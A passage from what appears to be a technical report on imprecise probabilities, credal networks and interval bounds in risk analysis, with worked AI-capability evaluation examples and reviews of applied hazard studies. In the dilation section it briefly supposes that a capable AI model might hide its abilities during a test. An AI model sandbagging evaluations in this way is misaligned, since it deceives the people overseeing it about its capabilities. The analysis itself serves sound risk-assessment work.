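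Modern computers would do better, but growth this steep soon cancels any gain in speed. These networks, however, had random tables and a good deal of evidence, so few of their inputs would have had an obvious direction. An AND/OR model without evidence needs only two runs, whether it has 30 nodes or 300. That takes far less computation than a simulation that draws ten thousand sets of inputs from second-order distributions and runs the model on each. If the treewidth is too large for even one run, the analyst cannot calculate an exact point value either.

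Computational difficulty is a poor reason to reject bounds for a model with tens of nodes that multiplies the probabilities of an attack's steps or combines a few routes to harm. It is a better reason when the model has many variables with three or more values, or when analysts must update it on many observations. Even then, it is mainly a reason to avoid exact bounds, because the method of Wijk and colleagues gives a guaranteed outer bound in time proportional to the size of the circuit built from the network.

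## What evidence does to the bounds

To update a credal set, an analyst applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and takes the lowest and highest results as the new bounds. The distributions have no weights, so one that gave the evidence a probability of one in a thousand can still determine a bound. In a Bayesian analysis with a second-order distribution, the candidate distributions do have weights, and updating also shifts weight towards those that gave the evidence the highest probability.

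### Evidence that may have probability zero

Bayes' rule gives no answer for a distribution that assigns the evidence probability zero. The standard treatment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drops such distributions and updates the rest. Natural extension is more cautious and returns the vacuous interval whenever the lower probability of the evidence is zero, because a distribution that gives an event probability zero sets no limits on what is likely if the event happens anyway.

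The two treatments can give very different bounds. Suppose P(C), the probability that a model is capable, is in [0, 0.6], and a test flags 80% of capable models and never flags others. The probability of a flag is then in [0, 0.48]. If the test flags the model, P(C) rises to 1 in every distribution where it was positive. Dropping the one distribution with P(C) = 0 therefore makes capability certain, while natural extension gives [0, 1]. Dropping it is sensible if the test really has no false alarms. But if a zero false-alarm rate was only a convenient simplification, the flag may mean that the model of the test is wrong, and certainty would be a mistake.

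Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* mentions two other options. The analyst can require every distribution to give a positive probability to anything that might happen, or can state conditional probabilities directly instead of deriving them by division. The problem does not arise in the four-node example because the lower probabilities of a flag (0.22) and a clean evaluation (0.34) are both above zero.

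### A clean evaluation

Suppose the evaluation in the four-node example does not flag the model. This clean result is between 0.1 / 0.9 and 0.3 / 0.7 times as likely for a capable model as for an incapable one, or between 0.111 and 0.429 times. Multiplying the initial odds of capability, 0.25 to 1.5, by these ratios gives odds from 0.028 to 0.643, so the probability of C is now in [0.027, 0.391]. The result has no bearing on the safeguards, so the bounds on serious harm are

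lower: 0.027 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00014

upper: 0.391 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0313.

After the evaluation, the lower bound falls from 0.001 by a factor of about seven, while the upper bound falls from 0.048 by only about a third. A safety argument depends on the upper bound, which the favorable result changes little because the worst case combines the highest initial probability of capability with the least accurate version of the test.

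If the test raises no flag, the interval for C narrows slightly, from a width of 0.4 to 0.36. After a flag, it widens to 0.56. The table compares these results with those for a test whose error rates are known exactly, with flag probabilities of 0.8 for capable models and 0.2 for others.

| Result | C, with exact error rates | C, with the example's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0.2, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.6] |
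| Clean | [0.059, 0.273] | [0.027, 0.391] |
| Flag | [0.5, 0.857] | [0.368, 0.931] |

Before the evaluation, the upper odds of capability are six times the lower odds. With exact error rates, that ratio stays at six, because a given result multiplies both odds by the same number. With the example's intervals for the error rates, it rises to about 23 after either result. A clean result moves the probability interval towards zero, where even a large ratio between odds is a small difference in probability. A flag moves it across the middle of the scale, where the same ratio covers more than half of the range.

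In this example, better measurement of the test's error rates would prevent the widening, but that does not always work. If C started at [0.02, 0.1], a flag from the test with exact error rates would move it to [0.075, 0.308], nearly three times as wide.

More evidence can still lower the upper bound. A second clean result from an independent test with the same intervals would reduce the upper probability of C to 0.216 and the upper bound on harm to 0.017. If both tests miss the same problems, the second one lowers these bounds much less.

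### Dilation

A flag widens the interval for C and moves it upwards, while a clean result moves it downwards. In dilation, by contrast, the new interval is wider than the old one and contains it, whatever the analyst observes.

Suppose C has a probability of exactly 0.5. An evaluator knows whether the model is capable, but a fault inverts the report with probability r, regardless of what the report would have been. Bayes' rule gives

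P(C | report of "capable") = 0.5 × (1 − r) / [0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.5 × r] = 1 − r

P(C | report of "not capable") = 0.5 × r / [0.5 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r)] = r.

If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the interval for C is [0, 1] after either report. So the analyst knows before opening the report that the exact probability of C will become a vacuous interval.

None of the individual distributions becomes less certain. With r = 0.1, the probability of C moves from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the report. With r = 0.9, it moves the opposite way. The two distributions give C the same probability before the report and different probabilities afterwards, because the same report is evidence for C under one and against it under the other. The interval [0, 1] does not show this pattern, and according to the encyclopedia, an interval alone does not properly represent a belief state.

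Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Pedersen and Wheeler restate its main theorems in *Demystifying Dilation*. If dilation occurs, then for each possible report, the event and the report are negatively correlated under any distribution that attains the new lower probability, and positively correlated under any that attains the new upper probability. If the credal set is closed and convex, it must also contain a distribution in which the event and the report are independent. In the example, a report of "capable" is negatively correlated with C when r is above 0.5, positively correlated when r is below 0.5, and independent when r is 0.5. Dilation is therefore impossible if the analyst knows that the report is independent of the event, or knows whether their correlation is positive or negative.

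These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed conditions meant to be both, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, found cases where the proposals fail.

A small change to the four-node example produces dilation. In the original example, the probability of a flag is in [0.7, 0.9] for capable models and [0.1, 0.3] for others, so a flag is evidence of capability in every distribution. Suppose the analyst suspects that a capable model might hide its abilities during the test, and widens the first interval to [0.1, 0.9]. A clean result then changes the interval for C from [0.2, 0.6] to [0.027, 0.659], and a flag changes it to [0.077, 0.931]. Both new intervals contain the old one. In a separately specified network like this, dilation occurs whenever the two intervals for a flag overlap by more than a shared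 endpoint.

### Whether dilation is a defect

Critics object that dilation can make information harmful. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information is worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) that dilation conflicts with this result. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the model is capable. Before the evaluator's report, the ticket is worth exactly 50 cents. After either report, a buyer who relies on the lower probability would pay nothing for it, so a holder who plans to sell to such a buyer would pay to keep the report sealed.

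The philosopher Roger White considers a similar case decisive against imprecise probabilities. Someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, and announces only whether they match. The announcement dilates the probability that the fair coin landed heads from 1/2 to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. White finds it absurd that anyone should change their view of the fair coin after learning that it matches a coin they know nothing about. The case is mathematically the same as the inverted report, with the second coin's probability of tails in place of r.

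James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, accepts the dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler quote his reply that the announcement is highly relevant to the fair coin even for someone who knows nothing about the second coin. Treating the announcement as independent of the fair coin would require the second coin to be fair too, and nobody has evidence of that.

Pedersen and Wheeler think both philosophers overlook the difference between stochastic independence and epistemic irrelevance. If the analyst knows that a report is irrelevant to an event, the credal set should reflect this, and a set built that way need not dilate. They call dilation "improper" when the set leaves out such knowledge. They argue that White's case has a consistent model in which the announcement depends on the fair coin but is irrelevant to the estimate for it, though they do not insist that it is the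 right one.

Topey raises a further problem for Joyce in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires people's present beliefs to match the beliefs they expect to have later. If C will be at [0, 1] after either report, the principle seems to require [0, 1] now, although the probability of C is 0.5. Topey argues that Joyce's account can therefore lead to inconsistent beliefs, and that its supporters must either reject the principle or accept an exact probability in White's case.

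Changing the updating rule can avoid dilation. Henry Kyburg's theory always selects the most precise estimate available, so it conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study rules that can narrow the bounds instead. However, Gong and Meng argue in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) that bounds that narrow whatever the evidence turns out to be should be just as unsettling as dilation, since the analyst could claim the extra precision without looking at the evidence. They also stress that the same credal set can dilate under one updating rule and not under another.

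In the inverted-report case, Joyce's side has the better account of what the analyst knows. Once the report arrives, the candidate values of r give different probabilities for C, and a single number would hide this. The objection about paying to avoid information is a good one, but it applies to a way of making decisions from lower bounds. In a risk model, dilation is also a useful warning that the analyst has not established whether a test result is evidence for or against C, and an evaluation with that problem cannot support a claim of safety.

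### Belief inertia

If an analyst who knows nothing about C enters the vacuous interval, [0, 1], ordinary evidence cannot narrow it. Ordinary evidence here means anything that could happen whether or not the model is capable.

In the test with exact flag probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each flag multiplies the odds of capability by four, so ten independent flags multiply them by about a million. A starting probability of one in a million rises to about 0.51, but one in a trillion rises only to about one in a million. The vacuous set contains distributions with arbitrarily small starting probabilities, so the lower bound remains 0. For the same reason, clean results don't reduce the upper bound. With C at [0, 1] and the other inputs as before, the bounds on serious harm remain [0, 0.08] even after a thousand clean evaluations.

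Philosophers call this belief inertia. Each distribution that starts strictly between 0 and 1 approaches the truth as evidence accumulates, but there are always others with further to go. Joyce accepts the result for a coin of completely unknown bias. In a passage Vallinder quotes, Joyce writes that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view of how the data should change one's beliefs.

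### Near-ignorance and imperfect observation

Walley proposed near-ignorance as a way around this problem. A near-ignorant set is vacuous about some quantities, such as the probability of an incident in the next trial, but not about everything. The usual example is the imprecise Dirichlet model, whose bounds for the next trial start at [0, 1] and narrow as observations accumulate.

*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) extends the earlier proof that recording errors stop the imprecise Dirichlet model from learning. The extended result covers every near-ignorant set of priors. If the data have a positive probability for every possible value of the unknown rate, and this probability varies continuously with the rate, then any bounds that were vacuous before the data remain vacuous afterwards.

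Their main example is a medical test with known error rates, used to estimate the share of people who have a disease. If doctors could observe the disease directly, finding one healthy person would prove the share is below 100%. With an imperfect test, any negative result could be a missed case, so no number of negative results rules out a share of 100%. The set of priors includes some concentrated so heavily near 100% that the data cannot outweigh them.

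The same problem affects an analyst who wants to know what share of a developer's models are capable. After 100 clean evaluations, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives an interval of [0, 0.0196] for the probability that the next model is capable, if the evaluations are error-free. If they miss one in a thousand capable models and wrongly flag one in a thousand incapable ones, the interval is [0, 1]. If every model were capable, the probability of 100 clean results would be 10⁻³⁰⁰, but the set contains priors extreme enough to outweigh that. Adding such small error rates would barely change an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a single moderate prior.

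Piatti and colleagues also give exact conditions for learning under the imprecise Dirichlet model. The lower probability of illness rises above 0 only if at least one observed result could not have come from a healthy person, and the upper probability falls below 1 only if at least one could not have come from an ill person. A test without false alarms can therefore raise the lower bound, even if it misses many cases.

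Analysts have still used the model successfully in many applications, and Piatti and colleagues call the conflict with their theorem an open problem. Most users ignore observation errors and get useful intervals, but strictly speaking these are predictions about the next test result. A low upper bound on the probability of a flag implies a low upper bound on the probability of the capability only if the test rarely misses it.

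### Vallinder's generalisation

Vallinder argues that belief inertia affects almost everything for anyone who thinks a credal set should contain all the distributions compatible with the evidence. Before there is any evidence, very few distributions are ruled out. Some principles limit the set, such as the rule that someone who knows an event's objective chance should adopt it as their probability. But these principles constrain only conditional probabilities and leave open how probable each chance is. Every proposition that could be true or false therefore starts at [0, 1].

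A reasoner whose probability for a proposition starts at [0, 1] can narrow it only with evidence that settles the proposition or limits its chance. Knowledge of chances usually depends on a physical theory, for example about which features of a coin toss affect the result, and the theory's own probability also starts at [0, 1]. Deferring to an expert does not help, because the probability that this person is an expert starts at [0, 1] too. Vallinder concludes that such a reasoner would stay at [0, 1] on every proposition that the evidence does not logically prove or refute.

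This argument counts against one reason for using intervals, and Vallinder says it does not refute imprecise probabilities in general. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise probabilities. The original four-node example shows why a risk model can avoid inertia. C starts at [0.2, 0.6], and a clean result is evidence against capability under every distribution in the set. But an analyst who defends intervals because they add nothing to the evidence must explain what evidence excluded 0.1 and 0.7.

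### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to drop distributions that predicted the evidence badly. Vallinder describes a threshold rule that keeps only those that gave the evidence a probability above some limit. Suppose the probability of C starts at [0, 1], the test flags with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the limit is 0.3. A single flag moves the interval to [0.444, 1], so learning is possible again, but the order of the evidence now matters. A flag followed by a clean result gives [0.167, 0.556], while a clean result followed by a flag gives [0.444, 0.833]. With a limit of 0.5, either sequence eliminates every distribution. A related rule keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence its highest probability, and in this example a single flag would make capability certain.

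Another approach keeps all the distributions but weights them by how well each predicted the evidence. The interval may stay at [0, 1] while most of the weight moves to a small part of it. The analyst must then choose the starting weights, and reporting only the interval would omit everything learned from the evidence. The higher levels of uncertainty that Hibshman proposes serve a similar purpose. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, but if Hibshman's conjecture holds, the highest level implies probabilities that effectively do not dilate. For the inverted report, spreading belief evenly over r leaves the probability of C at 0.5 after either report, which hides the analyst's ignorance about the fault.

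The simplest remedy for a yes/no variable is to exclude extreme starting values, for example by replacing [0, 1] with [0.01, 0.99]. Four flags from the same test then raise the lower bound above one half, and ten raise it to 0.9999. With a starting interval of [0.000001, 0.999999], the lower bound needs ten flags to pass one half. The exact cut-off therefore matters little when independent evidence is plentiful, but a great deal when there is only one flag, which gives a lower bound of 0.04 with the first interval and 0.000004 with the second.

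Excluding extremes is harder when the unknown is a rate. Joyce mentioned limiting the average of each prior to a range such as 0.1 to 0.9, without endorsing it, and Vallinder proves that this does not work. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, a prior equivalent to 3,333 imaginary tosses, 89% of them heads, still gives a probability of 0.8 for heads on the next toss. Stronger priors can keep the probability anywhere in the original range, however many real tosses there are. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails instead, but that also limits only the average, so it fails for the same reason unless the total number of imaginary tosses is limited too.

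The imprecise Dirichlet model has the opposite weakness. It fixes the strength of the priors but lets their averages come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, which is why small observation errors stop it from learning. An analyst with imperfect tests can fix the strength and keep the averages away from 0 and 1. Piatti and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a similar restriction allowed learning, but they could not justify any particular cut-off. Vallinder would let people choose how much imprecision to adopt, which makes the choice openly subjective. Bounds from the restricted priors can respond to evidence, but they no longer represent everything the evidence leaves open. An analyst who reports them should therefore state the cut-off and show how changing it affects the bounds.

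## How fast bounds widen, and how wide they were in applied risk studies

In a long chain of moderately uncertain steps, the upper bound can be hundreds of times the lower bound. How fast bounds widen depends on the model's structure, which inputs are uncertain and whether those inputs are linked. In four published risk studies outside AI, most of the final intervals were much narrower than such a chain can produce.

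### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Suppose an attack requires k steps, and the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, is in [l, u]. The bounds on the whole attack are

lower = lᵏ and upper = uᵏ,

and the ratio between them is (u / l)ᵏ. The table uses steps with a probability in [0.3, 0.7].

| Steps | Lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
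| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.343 | 12.7 | 0.316 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | 0.118 | 161 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.028 | 4,784 | 0.028 |

The difference between the bounds shrinks because both approach zero. For small risks, the ratio between them is usually more useful, since probabilities of 0.0007 and 0.118 call for very different precautions. If the steps have different intervals, the analyst multiplies their ratios to get the overall ratio. In the four-node example, the ratios are 3 for C, 4 for F and 4 for harm given both, so the bounds on harm differ by a factor of 48.

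To keep the ratio of upper to lower bound below 10 over six steps, the ratio for each step would have to be below 1.47, as in [0.41, 0.6]. Few experts could defend intervals that narrow for steps nobody has observed. Adding detail to a model can also widen the bounds. If an expert knows a step's probability to within a factor of 2 and the analyst splits that step in two, the expert must know each new probability to within a factor of 1.41 to keep the overall bounds as narrow as before.

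The extreme values occur only when all six probabilities are at their low ends or all six are at their high ends. A simulation that draws the six values independently gives a much narrower range, because high and low draws partly cancel.

Alternative routes behave differently. If any one of n independent routes is enough for an attack, the bounds are

lower = 1 − (1 − l)ⁿ and upper = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

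If six independent routes each have a probability in [0.3, 0.7], the probability that at least one succeeds is in [0.882, 0.9993]. This interval is less precise than it looks, because the probability that every route fails is in [0.0007, 0.118], the same bounds as for the six-step chain. If each route's probability is instead in [0.001, 0.01], the probability that at least one succeeds is in [0.006, 0.059]. The ratio of these bounds is 9.8, slightly less than the ratio of 10 for a single route.

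The ratio of the upper to the lower bound for a set of independent routes cannot exceed the largest ratio for any one of them. If every route becomes ten times less likely, the combined probability falls by at most a factor of ten, because the routes overlap less. Adding routes therefore doesn't compound relative uncertainty as adding steps does. Three independent routes of six steps each give [0.0022, 0.313], a ratio of 143, compared with 161 for one route.

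### One wholly unknown input

A vacuous input does not necessarily make the result vacuous. If nobody knows anything about whether safeguards fail, P(F) is in [0, 1] and the bounds on harm are

lower: 0.2 × 0 × 0.05 = 0

upper: 0.6 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.12.

The lower bound falls to zero, but the upper bound is only two and a half times the original 0.048, because the other two inputs still limit it. In the six-step chain, one unknown step raises the upper bound from 0.118 to 0.168, and three unknown steps raise it to 0.343.

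An unknown route instead raises the upper bound to 1 and leaves the lower bound set by the known routes unchanged. An analyst can therefore still show that a risk is low when the probability of a step is unknown, but not when the probability of a whole route is unknown.

Often only some rows of a table are unknown. If all the other probabilities are exact, the width of the resulting interval is the total probability of the situations in which the unknown rows apply. For example, if nobody knows how operators behave in a storm, and there is a storm 1% of the time, the interval for the probability of an operator error is 0.01 wide. A table with many vacuous rows can still give a narrow interval if those rows rarely apply.

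### Finding the input whose width matters most

A simple way to compare inputs is to fix each one in turn at a single value and see how much the bounds narrow. The table shows the results for the bounds on harm, with each input fixed at the midpoint of its interval.

| Input fixed | Width of its interval | Bounds on harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | [0.001, 0.048] | 48 |
| C | 0.4 | [0.002, 0.032] | 16 |
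| F | 0.3 | [0.0025, 0.03] | 12 |
| Harm, given C and F | 0.15 | [0.0025, 0.03] | 12 |

Input C has the widest interval, but setting it to a single value narrows the result least. When a model multiplies probabilities, an input's effect on the width of the result depends on the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound, and C has the smallest ratio. When a model combines rare alternative routes to an outcome, the total probability is close to the sum of the routes' probabilities, so the effect depends on the difference between the bounds.

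Fixing an input at its midpoint assumes that research would find a value near the middle of the interval. If the true value of P(F) were 0.4, the upper bound on harm would still be 0.048. An analyst who needs a low upper bound should therefore also consider how likely research is to lower the input's upper bound.

The test result can change which of the test's two rates widens the bounds more. After the evaluation flags the model, the upper odds of capability are about 23 times the lower odds. This ratio is the product of 6 from the initial interval for C, 3 from the false-alarm rate and 1.3 from the detection rate. After a clean result the ratio is the same, but the detection rate contributes the factor of 3 and the false-alarm rate contributes 1.3. A developer whose model has just passed the test would therefore learn more from measuring how often the test misses capable models than how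 often it raises false alarms.

In a larger network, this comparison requires recalculating the bounds for every input. *An open toolbox for the reduction, inference computation and sensitivity analysis* (Tolo, Patelli and Beer) describes credal network software that includes sensitivity analysis.

### Constraints that link inputs

Knowledge about how inputs are related can narrow the bounds without changing any interval, but only if it rules out a combination of inputs that produces one of the bounds. In the six-step chain, requiring all six probabilities to be equal changes nothing, because both bounds already use equal values. Limiting their average does narrow the bounds. Suppose pooled records show that the six probabilities average between 0.45 and 0.55, without showing which steps are hard. The highest possible product is then 0.55⁶, or 0.028. The lowest is 0.0053, with two steps at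 0.7, one at 0.4 and three at 0.3. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound falls from 161 to about 5.

Requiring uncertain probabilities to be equal can also narrow the bounds considerably when a bound would otherwise take them from opposite ends of their intervals. Antonucci considers two sensors that report on the same yes/no fact, with a starting probability of 0.5 for "yes". Suppose each sensor is right with a probability in [0.9, 1]. If both report "yes", the probability of "yes" is in [0.988, 1]. If they disagree, it is in [0, 1], because either sensor could be the perfect one. Antonucci considers this wide interval an advantage over an exact model, which would give about 0.5 and so present ignorance as a judgment that both answers are about equally likely.

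The vacuous result depends heavily on assuming that a sensor might be perfect. If the upper limit on reliability is 0.99 instead of 1, the interval after the sensors disagree is [0.083, 0.917]. The result also depends on letting the two reliabilities differ, although Antonucci calls the sensors identical. If both sensors are imperfect and equally reliable, their conflicting reports cancel, and the probability is exactly 0.5 whatever that reliability is.

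### Debris flows in southern Switzerland

Antonucci and Andrea Salvetti, an expert on natural hazards, built a credal network for debris flows, which are fast-moving mixtures of water, soil and rock. The network estimates how thick a layer of debris heavy rain could set moving in a stream bed. It uses three thickness classes, and the highest, over 50 centimetres, indicates a serious hazard.

Intervals for variables such as geology and land use came from applying the imprecise Dirichlet model to a Swiss database. Salvetti supplied intervals for others, including channel width and grain size. Physical formulas determined the remaining variables exactly from their parents.

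They tested the network on six sites in the canton of Ticino where debris flows had happened, using the rainfall expected there once in ten years. The probability of the highest class ranged from 0.416 to 0.982 across the sites. The lower and upper bounds agreed to three decimals at five sites and were 0.639 and 0.652 at the other. Antonucci attributes this precision to the formulas and to the amount of evidence about each site.

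A more realistic version of one case assumed that the observer could not tell which of three grain sizes was present. The network treated the choice among the three as wholly unknown, and the probability of the highest class went from 0.982 to [0.949, 0.988], so the hazard was still clear.

Narrow bounds did not always mean a confident prediction. At the place with the lowest hazard, the network gave a probability of 0.416 for the highest class and 0.388 for the middle one. The upper and lower bounds on each probability were nearly equal, so narrower input intervals would not have helped to choose between the classes.

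The bounds also do not account for uncertainty about the physics, because the formulas follow one theory of how debris flows begin. Antonucci mentions that other researchers had recently proposed a different explanation. The test could not reveal false alarms, since all six places had experienced a debris flow.

A larger application covered 6,005 points in the basin of one Alpine creek. Its maps separate points where the network predicts the lowest hazard class from points where it cannot exclude a higher one. The second group includes both points with a clearly high hazard and points where the bounds were too wide to determine the class, so the maps do not show how often the bounds were too wide.

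### Aircraft in a no-fly zone

*Credal networks for military identification problems* (Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2007) addressed a problem with much poorer data. When an aircraft enters a restricted zone, such as the one around the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Swiss Air Force must judge why. The pilot may be a "renegade" planning an attack, a provocateur, or someone who has strayed off course or has a damaged aircraft.

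The network has nine variables for the aircraft and its behaviour, such as its type, height, flight path and response to radio calls. Several sensors may observe the same variable, and the network models how reliable each sensor is in the current weather and terrain. There were too few past intrusions to estimate probabilities from records, so military experts supplied intervals for the main variables. For the sensors, they chose from a few quality levels, which the researchers converted into intervals. For instance, a good sensor identifies an aircraft's type correctly with a probability in [0.9, 1].

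Antonucci's thesis includes a simulated intrusion in which a provocateur flies a helicopter very low without sending an identification code. The four possible explanations were a renegade, a provocateur, a damaged aircraft, and a pilot who had strayed off course, and all started out equally likely. After the observations, the upper probability of a renegade was zero, and a pilot off course was less likely than either a provocateur or a damaged aircraft under every allowed distribution. The bounds could not separate those last two, but with better observations of the helicopter's height, they identified the provocateur correctly.

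This partial answer is useful because it excluded the most dangerous explanation and identified the measurement that would resolve the rest. But an upper probability of exactly zero requires every allowed distribution to assign zero probability to a renegade who behaves like this, which is possible only if the experts' tables contain zeros. Small positive probabilities in their place would have left some chance of an attack. The researchers had also repeatedly adjusted the network to match the experts' judgements, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that it is right. Antonucci acknowledges that the network needed more thorough validation.

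### Flooding at a nuclear power station

Tolo, Patelli and Beer (2016), in *Robust vulnerability analysis of nuclear facilities subject to external hazards*, studied Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England. They modelled a flood that stops the cooling of the pond where the station keeps its used fuel. If nobody refills the pond in time, the water evaporates and exposes the fuel.

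The network has 63 nodes. Some, such as those for wave heights, have ordinary probability distributions, and others have intervals. The interval for sea level rise, for example, runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of official projections. The interval for emergency hydrant failure is [0.0048, 0.3], while the interval for failure of the station's substation is much narrower, at [0.00567, 0.00572]. The table shows some of the results for the earliest and latest periods.

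| Event | 2010–2039 | 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding around the station | [0.00625, 0.0205] | [0.00877, 0.110] |
| Exposed fuel, if cooling fails | [0.0062, 0.0210] | [0.00873, 0.112] |
| Exposed fuel | [3.3, 11.6] in a billion | [9.1, 297] in a billion |

The ratio of the upper to the lower bound on exposed fuel grows from 3.5 to 33, but even the highest upper bound is less than a third of one in a million. Tolo and colleagues treat risks below about one in a million as negligible, so the width made no difference to their main conclusion. It is less clear whether the risk will rise, because both bounds increase but the two intervals overlap slightly.

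Tolo and colleagues call for tools that trace the width of a result to its inputs, and their figures allow a rough attempt. For the latest period, the interval for exposed fuel after a cooling failure has a ratio of 12.8 and is almost identical to the interval for flooding around the station, which would block the access road and prevent outside help from refilling the pond. The probability of the cooling failure contributes a ratio of only about 2.6. Better projections of sea level would therefore narrow the result most. The interval for the hydrants is much wider, with a ratio of about 60, but it matters little because the most likely cause of a cooling failure is a flood inside the station, which would also disable the hydrants.

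The upper bound is low because the model assumes that components fail independently. The model gives a probability of 8 to 81 in a billion that all four emergency generators fail when the station is not flooded, which implies that each generator fails with a probability between about 0.01 and 0.017. If the generators shared a weakness, all four could fail together with a probability of up to 0.017.

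In the latest period, the station has closed and no longer generates its own power, so cooling fails if the generators and the outside supply fail together. Combining 0.017 with the substation's failure rate gives about 1 in 10,000, some 35 times the model's upper bound for a cooling failure. The fuel would be exposed only if the refilling also failed, but the published bounds do not cover this case.

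### Operator errors on offshore oil vessels

Morais, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues (2021), in *Robust data-driven human reliability analysis using credal networks*, used vacuous intervals wherever data were missing. They modelled the release of gas from storage tanks on floating oil installations, which prevents dangerous pressure but can let the vapour reach a spark and ignite in unfavourable wind. The network links the crew's possible errors to conditions such as poor procedures or a lack of training.

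Almost all the probabilities came from a database of 238 major accidents in various industries. If no accident matched a combination of conditions, Morais and colleagues entered [0, 1] in that row, because an unrecorded combination may still be possible. The usual alternatives are to enter 0.5 or ask experts, and both would hide the gap in the data.

| Error | Bounds |
|---|---|
| Missing the pressure reading | [0.16, 0.17] |
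| Misjudging whether lightning is likely | [0.034, 0.042] |
| Deciding wrongly whether to continue | [0.08, 0.34] |
| Operating the valve wrongly | [0.101, 0.178] |

Vacuous rows add little width when the combinations of parent values they cover are rare, as in the lightning estimate. Five of the sixteen rows in its table are [0, 1], but the resulting interval is only 0.008 wide. Because the parents' probabilities are exact, this width equals the total probability of the five combinations missing from the database. About two such cases would be expected in 238 accidents, so their absence is unremarkable.

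These bounds show that misjudging lightning is the least common of the four errors. They don't show whether crews are more likely to miss the pressure reading or to decide wrongly, because one interval lies inside the other. Merging some of the network's nodes gave narrower intervals for several tasks, including this decision, so the width depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the task. The algorithm also relies on linear programming, so the intervals may be too narrow.

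The treatment of combinations that appear only a few times is a more serious problem. Seven of the other eleven rows in the lightning table give the error a probability of exactly zero. If such a row were based on a single accident, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 would give [0, 0.67]. Morais and colleagues' method instead goes from [0, 1] to a probability of exactly 0 or 1 after one record, so its final intervals understate the effect of scarce data.

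The database also contains only accidents, so the probability of 0.159 for misreading the wind comes from the share of major accidents that involved this mistake. Morais and colleagues interpret it to mean that operators make the mistake in 159 of every thousand readings, but the error rate in routine work may be very different, and none of the intervals allows for this.

### How often the bounds settled the question

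The bounds were enough to answer the main question in two of the four studies. They were nearly exact for the six debris-flow sites, and at Sizewell even the upper bound was below the level that mattered. In the other two studies, the bounds gave only partial answers. One study could exclude some explanations for the intruding aircraft, and the other could separate some operator errors but not others. None of the main results was the vacuous interval [0, 1], although researchers may be less likely to publish a model that produces it.

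Four studies are too few to estimate a success rate, and none compared its bounds with observed frequencies. They also had advantages that a chain of six poorly known steps lacks. Physical formulas fixed much of the debris-flow model, engineers had failure records for the equipment at Sizewell, and the missing rows in the offshore model rarely applied. But some of the precision came from treating doubtful assumptions as exact, including the theory of debris flows, the independence of the generators and the zeros based on accident records.

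## How current AI risk models treat unknown parameters, and one recalculated with bounds

The usual alternative to bounds is to put a second-order distribution on each unknown parameter and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every parameter, runs the model, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts often report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

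### Why simulated ranges are narrower than bounds

The chain of six steps, each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, has bounds of [0.0007, 0.118]. If an analyst assumes that every value between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely and draws the six values independently, 90% of the products fall between about 0.005 and 0.034. This is about a sevenfold range, compared with a 161-fold range for the bounds.

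Most of the difference comes from high and low draws cancelling out. The chance that all six values land in the top tenth of their ranges is one in a million.

The analyst also chose the shape of the distribution, and other shapes fit the same limits. The table compares some of them. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, rather than the same difference.

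| How the six probabilities vary | Central 90% of products | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, uniform | 0.005 to 0.034 | 0.016 |
| Independently, log-uniform | 0.003 to 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Independently, each either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance | 0.002 to 0.050 | 0.016 |
| All together, uniform | 0.001 to 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Anything within the limits (bounds) | 0.0007 to 0.118 | not defined |

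In this example, dependence between the six unknown probabilities affects the result more than the shape of their distributions. If the probabilities rise and fall together, the simulated range is nearly as wide as the bounds, and the average risk almost doubles. The chance that the risk exceeds 0.05 is about 1% with independent uniform draws and 23% if the values move together. An analyst who knows only the limits on the six probabilities has no evidence for either figure.

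### Ignorance and variability

Scott Ferson and Lev Ginzburg objected to this use of simulation in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (1996). Ignorance here is epistemic uncertainty, and variability is real variation between cases, such as differences between companies' defences. They argued that analysts should use probability theory for variability and interval arithmetic for ignorance, because a simulation that treats ignorance as variability can give unjustifiably precise results.

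If an attacker tries thousands of companies, strong defences at some offset weak defences at others, so the share of attacks that succeed will be close to the true average success rate. But the analyst may not know that average, and if they set it too low, the error will not shrink as more companies are attacked.

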